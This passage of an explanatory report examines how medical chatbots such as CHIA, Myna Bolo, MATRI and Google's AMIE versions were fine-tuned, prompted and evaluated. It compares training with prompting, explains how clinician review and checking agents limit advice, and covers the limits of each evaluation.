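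These hours don't improve the chatbot until someone acts on what the experts find. A small test also misses rare failures. Even if all 100 answers pass, the true failure rate could still be about 3%. A developer who chooses fine-tuning needs such a test anyway, so it makes sense to pay for the test first and buy training labels only if prompt changes don't fix the failures.

### What CHIA's developers trained

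CHIA is a chatbot that counsels people in English and Spanish about PrEP, medicine that prevents HIV infection. In *Evaluation of an Artificial Intelligence Conversational Chatbot to Enhance HIV Preexposure Prophylaxis*, Tao, Pavlick and colleagues report that they fine-tuned GPT-4o for motivational interviewing and also used prompts and retrieval from a set of questions and answers that their team had checked.

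The training data came from 2,000 annotated dialogues, half from a counselling website and half from Reddit support forums. The paper describes supervised fine-tuning on these dialogues, followed by DPO on a file that ranked some responses above others. But it also describes converting the dialogues into a "vector database" and using this to fine-tune the model, although a vector database stores text for retrieval and doesn't change a model's weights.

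The team most likely did train GPT-4o with both methods and described the data preparation badly. The paper doesn't give the number of preference pairs or the training settings. It also doesn't compare CHIA with untuned GPT-4o using the same prompt and documents, so readers can't tell what training added.

Four staff members posed as users and rated 296 responses from 1 to 5. Accuracy averaged 4.4, but the Spanish version was weaker at counselling. It scored 2.0 for drawing out the user's own reasons for change (4.0 in English) and 2.7 for affirmation (4.2 in English). Only the difference in affirmation is significant in the paper's table, although according to its summary nearly all such differences are. Different people rated each language, so some of the gap may come from the raters.

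If the gap is real, the training data may explain it, since dialogues from these two sources were probably almost all in English. Tao and colleagues plan both better prompts and more preference training for Spanish. They fixed another problem without either, by adding a way to leave the HIV risk assessment after CHIA had once continued with it when the user didn't want it.

### Criteria from one country applied in another

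Experts' criteria can be wrong outside the setting they were written for. *Beyond the Rubric* (Dey et al., 2025) tested Myna Bolo, a sexual and reproductive health chatbot for women in a poor community in Mumbai, on HealthBench. Physicians from 60 countries wrote HealthBench's rubrics. Myna Bolo answered 244 of 330 single-message questions and scored low, although local health workers had rated several of the answers highly.

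| Question | Myna Bolo's answer | HealthBench's criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Is breastfeeding in public legal? | No Indian law forbids it; a shawl gives privacy | Mention US protections and differences between countries |
| Which fish are safe in pregnancy? | Low-mercury fish sold in India, such as rohu and katla | Name fish from a list based on the US market |
| What does a contraceptive coil cost? | Free in government hospitals; private fees vary | Mention US insurance and prices in dollars |
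| "heavy bleed 48 need red flags??" | Advice on 48 hours of bleeding | Advice for a 48-year-old |

Some of these criteria are reasonable for a general chatbot that doesn't know where the user lives but wrong for one that serves a single city. Other low scores may reflect real weaknesses. A woman who had given birth two weeks earlier wrote that she was crying every day and couldn't sleep. Myna Bolo suggested herbal tea, warm milk and meditation, and told her to consult a doctor. Dey and colleagues reasonably object to a criterion that required the names of antidepressants, but the reply, as they summarize it, doesn't ask about thoughts of self-harm.

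They don't report how many of the low scores came from local differences, and some of them work for the organization that built the chatbot. They recommend keeping HealthBench and adding regional criteria with dates. For the fish question, one criterion could be whether the answer warns against high-mercury fish sold where the woman lives.

The same problem is harder to see in a preference dataset. A local physician can read "mention US insurance" in a rubric and delete it. A preference pair may only show that physicians preferred the answer about insurance to the one about free government hospitals. Training on that pair with DPO would make the insurance answer more likely in Mumbai too. Methods for noisy labels such as DPO-PRO wouldn't help if the physicians who labeled the data all agreed.

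Before buying such a dataset, a developer could ask three local clinicians to judge 200 of its pairs again without seeing the labels. At the earlier rates, this would take 40 hours and cost $6,000. The sample should include many questions on law, food, prices, medicines and where to find care, because local answers are most likely to differ on these topics. Pairs about clear explanations may transfer better, but CHIA's Spanish results are a reason to check counselling style too. Written reasons for each preference would make a dataset much easier to adapt.

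### Unusual symptoms, long conversations and less common languages

Rules work best for symptoms that someone thought to include. Severe itching of the palms and soles late in pregnancy can be a sign of cholestasis, a liver condition that can endanger the baby. Neither MATRI's published danger phrases nor the emergency signs listed in its prompt cover it. The 22 emergency descriptions might cover it, but the paper doesn't print them.

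Rules can also fail on symptoms they do include. To avoid false alarms from messages such as "no heavy bleeding", MATRI ignores a danger phrase if a word like "no" or "not" appears in the 50 characters before it. As described, this would also suppress the warning for "no fever but heavy bleeding since morning". Later checks would probably catch a case this plain, but experts still need to test rules with messages they didn't anticipate when writing them.

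Long conversations are a larger gap. MATRI's published procedure takes one message at a time, with optional details such as the week of pregnancy. If a woman mentions swelling on Monday and a headache on Tuesday, neither message might be flagged, although the two symptoms together suggest pre-eclampsia. Active users in the pilot sent 5.3 messages on average, but the triage test used single messages. Flo's prepared cases had at most three user messages each, and King acknowledges that running questions in batches of up to ten doesn't reproduce a sustained conversation. A developer could have the model keep a list of symptoms and check the whole list at every turn. Xu and colleagues are working on clarifying questions, which would also help when a first message leaves out something important.

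Assamese had the most missed cases in MATRI's test, and the first fixed replies were only in English. Myna Bolo also works in Hindi, Marathi and a Hindi-English mix, but Dey and colleagues tested it only in English because most HealthBench questions are in English. Preference training might improve a model's Assamese, but it would need Assamese-speaking clinicians to judge the answers. The same clinicians could first translate the fixed replies, add the danger phrases that women in Assam use, and read a sample of real messages that MATRI let through.

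## Google's medical systems: what was trained and what was prompted

Google's medical systems have moved towards prompting, even though Google owns its models and can fine-tune them. MATRI's developers relied on other companies' models, and OpenAI's customers are losing the option to fine-tune. Google fine-tuned two early versions of AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), a research system that interviews patients and suggests diagnoses. For a later study with real patients, it used prompted Gemini models with no medical fine-tuning. In a simulated comparison, a newer Gemini model with a simple prompt outscored the older, fine-tuned model on 24 of 25 criteria.

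### From exam questions to conversations

Google built its first medical language model, Med-PaLM (2022), without changing the weights of the base model. It used a few dozen example answers written by clinicians to train a short series of numbers that the model received before each question. Med-PaLM scored about 67% on MedQA, the US licensing questions that Savage and colleagues also used. For Med-PaLM 2 (2023), Google fine-tuned the newer PaLM 2 on medical questions and answers, and the score rose to 86.5%.

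Later in 2023, Microsoft researchers reached 90.2% with GPT-4 and a prompting method called Medprompt. For each question, Medprompt finds similar questions with known answers and adds them to the prompt, along with reasoning that GPT-4 wrote for them. Medprompt then has GPT-4 answer the question several times with the options in different orders, and takes the most common answer. The result means that a developer without access to the weights could match a specialized model on exams. It doesn't show that prompting beats training on the same model, because GPT-4 and PaLM 2 are different base models.

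Exam questions supply the relevant symptoms and test results, which a doctor in a consultation has to find by asking. A Google paper, *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management* (2026), cites tests in which general models diagnosed much less accurately when they had to collect the information themselves.

### Two fine-tuned versions of AMIE

AMIE was Google's attempt to cover the whole conversation. The table lists the main versions for which Google has described the model and method.

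| Version | Base model | Fine-tuning | Work done by prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | PaLM 2 | Dialogues, medical questions, summaries | Not covered here |
| Disease management | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Dialogues, questions, summaries, then preferences | Two agents |
| Physician oversight | Gemini 2.0 Flash | None mentioned in the system description | Three agents |
| Boston clinic | Gemini 2.5 Pro, later Flash | No medical fine-tuning | Five phases of conversation |
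| Video | Gemini 3 Flash and 3.1 Pro | None mentioned in the system description | Three agents |

In this section, an agent is a model with its own prompt and task. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first version of Google's conversational diagnostic system, which was trained on transcripts of real consultations and dialogues simulated by models. In text chats with actors playing patients, the system diagnosed more accurately than primary care physicians.

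The second version, which Google first described in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), follows a patient over several visits. One agent talks to the patient. The other drafts four treatment plans while it retrieves clinical guidelines, then uses the guidelines to merge the drafts into one plan with citations. This takes about 80 seconds, so the second agent runs in the background while the first works from the latest plan.

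In the published peer reviews of *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2026), the researchers explained why they switched the base model from PaLM 2 to Gemini 1.5 Flash. Gemini 1.5 Flash could process two million tokens at once, compared with 8,000 for the PaLM 2 version, so it could work with a large collection of guidelines. It was also the most advanced base model available to them.

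They fine-tuned Gemini on dialogues, then trained a reward model on preference pairs and used it for reinforcement learning.

| Material | Pairs | How the preferred answer was chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Replies to a patient | 470 | A clinical expert compared two replies |
| Cardiology cases | 1,473 | The expert's own answer, by default |
| Breast cancer cases | 100 | The expert's own answer, by default |
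| Replies to a patient | 2,184 | Gemini 1.5 Pro scored both |
| Explanations of exam answers | 191 | Gemini 1.5 Pro scored both |
| Summaries of records | 65 | Gemini 1.5 Pro scored both |

Experts compared the two answers in only 470 of the 4,483 pairs. The cardiologists' answers were shorter and more specific than AMIE's, so the researchers rewrote AMIE's answers in the cardiologists' style. This probably kept the reward model from simply learning to prefer short answers.

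In a test with patient actors, AMIE and 21 primary care physicians handled 100 scenarios of three visits each. Specialists judged AMIE's plan for the first visit appropriate in 95% of cases, compared with 72% for the physicians. They judged its treatments precise enough in 96%, compared with 62% for the physicians. The physicians may have been a weak baseline, since they practised in Canada and India while the guidelines were British. A reviewer also called one physician's conduct in a sample conversation "highly questionable".

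### How much did the fine-tuning add?

Another reviewer asked whether AMIE's abilities came from the new base model, the training or the agents. In response, the researchers simulated the whole study, using Gemini 2.5 Flash to play the patients and grade the results. The table gives the share of 300 visits that Gemini rated favourably. "Full system" means the two agents and step-by-step reasoning, as in the study with actors.

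| Criterion | Gemini 1.5, simple prompt | Gemini 1.5, full system | Fine-tuned Gemini 1.5, full system | Gemini 2.5, simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks about family history | 64.3% | 84.7% | 90.0% | 95.0% |
| Checks that the patient understands | 62.7% | 77.3% | 80.7% | 88.7% |
| Most probable diagnosis | 87.7% | 91.3% | 91.7% | 96.0% |
| Refers urgent cases appropriately | 90.3% | 94.0% | 89.7% | 98.0% |
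| Appropriate management plan | 77.7% | 79.0% | 72.3% | 95.0% |
| Monitors and adjusts treatment | 67.0% | 82.3% | 73.0% | 91.3% |

Fine-tuning improved the interview but made the system worse at managing disease, which this version was built to do. Within the full system, the fine-tuned model scored higher than the unmodified one on seven of the 25 criteria and lower on 18. Many of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, though a drop of nine percentage points in monitoring probably isn't. The researchers suggest that training may have weakened the model's ability to follow instructions, because the training data didn't include the agents' prompts. They still defend using the fine-tuned model, arguing that good conversation was crucial in a study with actors.

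Given only a simple prompt, Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google released after the study with actors, did better in a simulation than the fine-tuned system on 24 of 25 criteria. The exception was asking about medical history, where it scored 99.7% and the fine-tuned system 100%. But Gemini 2.5 Flash also played the patient and did the grading, so it may have favoured its own style. The simulation also left out a fine-tuned Gemini 2.5 Flash, so it doesn't show whether the same training would have improved the newer model. Google's researchers still train medical models. Two of them who worked on the video version of AMIE also led *ResidencyRL*, in which clinicians preferred the trained model to its base model.

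Results were similar on RxQA, a test of drug knowledge. On the 300 questions based on US drug labels, Gemini 1.5 Flash scored 48.1% and the fine-tuned AMIE scored 59.0%. Giving the unmodified model the relevant labels raised its score to 69.0%, so retrieval helped more than training. Without labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73.1% and a version of AMIE built on it scored 74.0%, which reduced AMIE's lead over its base model from about 11 points to about one.

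How the researchers chose questions exaggerates some of these gaps. They kept questions that Gemini 1.5 Flash had answered correctly with the label and incorrectly without it, which pharmacists then revised. This selection lowers the older model's score without labels and makes both retrieval and AMIE's training look more useful, but it can't explain why AMIE added so little to Gemini 2.5 Pro.

One reviewer asked whether newer base models had already replaced AMIE. Another concluded that better base models were the main source of the gains. The evidence supports that conclusion for these tasks, but most of it comes from simulated patients and multiple-choice questions.

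### A version that leaves advice to a physician

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes g-AMIE, a version of AMIE that separates the interview from the advice. During the conversation, g-AMIE may ask questions but may not give a diagnosis or recommend tests, treatment or other steps tailored to the patient. Afterward, it writes a medical note and a draft message to the patient with a proposed diagnosis and plan. A physician can edit both, and the patient receives the message only if the physician approves it. The physician can also request a follow-up consultation instead.

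The prompt for the interviewing agent includes this limit, but the researchers thought an instruction alone was too weak. A worried patient may press for a diagnosis, and a model trained to be helpful may offer one. A second agent therefore checks every reply for individual advice and, if it finds any, rewrites the reply up to three times before the patient sees it. Its prompt includes a detailed definition of such advice and many examples. A third agent writes the note and the message.

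The researchers compared g-AMIE with two groups of clinicians working under the same limit, in 60 scenarios with patient actors. A separate group of experienced physicians reviewed the notes and messages without knowing who or what had conducted the interview.

| Measure | g-AMIE | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants | Primary care physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave no individual advice | 90.0% | 91.7% | 71.7% |
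| Definitely gave individual advice | 0% | 5% | 15% |
| First diagnosis correct | 81.7% | 63.3% | 53.3% |
| Message approved, with or without edits | 93.3% | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Good overall quality after review | 68.3% | 43.3% | 35.0% |

g-AMIE kept to the limit about as well as the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The remaining 10% were borderline cases, such as a suggestion that a patient keep a more detailed log of blood pressure readings. Only one person judged each conversation, and such judgments are uncertain. When three raters had earlier labelled 1,309 turns from older AMIE dialogues, they agreed 80% of the time.

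The comparison also disadvantages the physicians, who usually give advice as they talk and had no training in withholding it. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. The study is stronger evidence that prompts can keep a model from giving advice than that g-AMIE interviews patients better than physicians do.

Physicians' approval kept a licensed person responsible, but their edits didn't make g-AMIE's diagnoses more accurate overall. The edits improved the quality of its diagnoses in 6.7% of scenarios and reduced it in 21.7%. Reviewing a case took physicians about 40% less time than a full text consultation had in an earlier study.

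### Patients at a Boston clinic

Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE with patients of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center. They built it on Gemini 2.5 Pro "without any domain-specific fine-tuning". Prompts guide the conversation through five phases, from the first complaint to questions about the assessment. The system continually updates a summary of the case, a list of possible diagnoses, the information still missing and a draft plan. The team adapted these prompts from an earlier version of AMIE, using feedback from clinicians and conversations with simulated patients. Their description of the system gives no reason for leaving out fine-tuning.

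One hundred patients talked to AMIE by text up to five days before an urgent care appointment, while a physician watched. The physicians never had to stop a conversation for safety reasons, but they interjected in three, once to correct AMIE when it said a past operation was still to come. With no safety stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be as high as about 3%, as in King's test of 100 answers. The study also excluded pregnant patients, emergencies and mental health complaints, where mistakes could be especially dangerous.

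For 98 patients, the researchers compared AMIE's list with the final diagnosis in the medical record eight weeks after the appointment. The list included that diagnosis, or a very close one, in 88 cases (90%). It was among the first three suggestions in 75% of cases and came first in 56%. These figures may be somewhat too high because no test had confirmed the final diagnosis in 52 cases, and the treating physicians had often read AMIE's suggestions before the visit, which could have influenced their diagnoses.

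Evaluators who didn't know who had written each plan found no significant difference in safety or appropriateness between AMIE's plans and the physicians', but rated the physicians' plans significantly better for practicality and cost-effectiveness. The physicians could examine the patient and read the medical record, while AMIE had only the chat. Brodeur and colleagues suggest that this difference led AMIE to consider more possibilities and propose less practical plans. If so, adding the record to the prompt might help more than training on physicians' preferences.

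After 50 conversations, the team replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because the system had become too slow. The team expected only a minimal loss of quality, but the main results combine both models, so they don't show how much quality changed. If the team had fine-tuned Pro, it would have had to fine-tune Flash as well before continuing.

### Video calls and a larger trial

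*Towards Expert-level Medical AI for Real-time Video Consultations* (Nagda, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that divides the work between three agents. One speaks with the patient and uses only the last five seconds of video, to keep its replies fast. Another plans what to ask or examine next. The third uses a longer stretch of video to record signs such as a cough for the others to use later.

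In 100 scenarios with actors, evaluators rated this version as good as or better than ten physicians in history-taking, diagnosis, management and physical examination. The physicians had to keep their cameras off because AMIE had no face to show, which may have made it harder for them to build trust. The paper's summary reports that the actors still preferred the physicians for rapport, but Google's announcement, *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* (Palepu and Schaekermann, 2026), describes AMIE's ratings for rapport as favourable compared with the physicians'.

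Google is also running a nationwide randomized study with Included Health, a virtual care company. Palepu and Schaekermann described it as ongoing in August 2026 and gave no results. It could provide stronger evidence than the Boston study, which had no control group.

### Expert data after a change of base model

When Google moved AMIE from PaLM 2 to Gemini, it could no longer use the fine-tuned weights, but it kept much of the data. The old dialogues included real transcripts, which contained interruptions, notes such as "[laughing]" and physical examinations that can't take place in a text chat, and simulated ones, which often lacked recommendations. Google therefore used Gemini 1.5 Pro to rewrite the dialogues and add what the doctor would have known before a follow-up visit.

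In one example, Gemini turned a patient's fragmented account of bladder trouble into an orderly chat that opens with a greeting from AMIE. Gemini's instructions were to keep the clinical content but make the doctor's replies longer and very empathetic. The new model therefore learned its medical content from real consultations but its speaking style from Gemini. A developer who wants to preserve how expert clinicians talk would need those clinicians to check such rewrites.

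Preference pairs become outdated faster. Google reused experts' answers from its cardiology and breast cancer studies as preferred answers, and 256 other pairs compared two answers from Med-PaLM 2. Besides rejected answers that show an old model's mistakes, such a set may contain preferred answers worse than a newer model's own. Training the newer model on those pairs could make it worse. Before reusing a set, a developer could have clinicians compare a sample of the preferred answers with the new model's, then discard the kinds of pairs for which the clinicians prefer the new model's answers.

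Developers can also use expert labels to refine prompts instead of to train models. Medical students labelled dialogues from the first AMIE study for the presence of individual advice, and Vedadi and colleagues used these labels to refine the prompt of g-AMIE's checking agent.

Developers can reuse a prompt with the next model, but a better base model can make parts of it unnecessary. In the simulated study, the full system raised the score for monitoring treatment by 15 points with Gemini 1.5 Flash but by only five with Gemini 2.5 Flash. For management plans, the newer model did slightly worse with the full system (93.7%) than with the simple prompt (95.0%). After an upgrade, it makes sense to test a simple prompt first and keep only the extra steps that improve the results.

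Scenarios and rating scales stay useful longest. Vedadi and colleagues based their scenarios on conditions from the first AMIE study and adapted its rating scales, but they had to collect new ratings. Even Google couldn't rerun its oldest system. When a reviewer asked how much the new base model had contributed, the researchers replied that their infrastructure no longer supported PaLM 2. Developers should therefore save a model's answers to the full set of test cases before retiring it, so that clinicians can compare them with its successor's.
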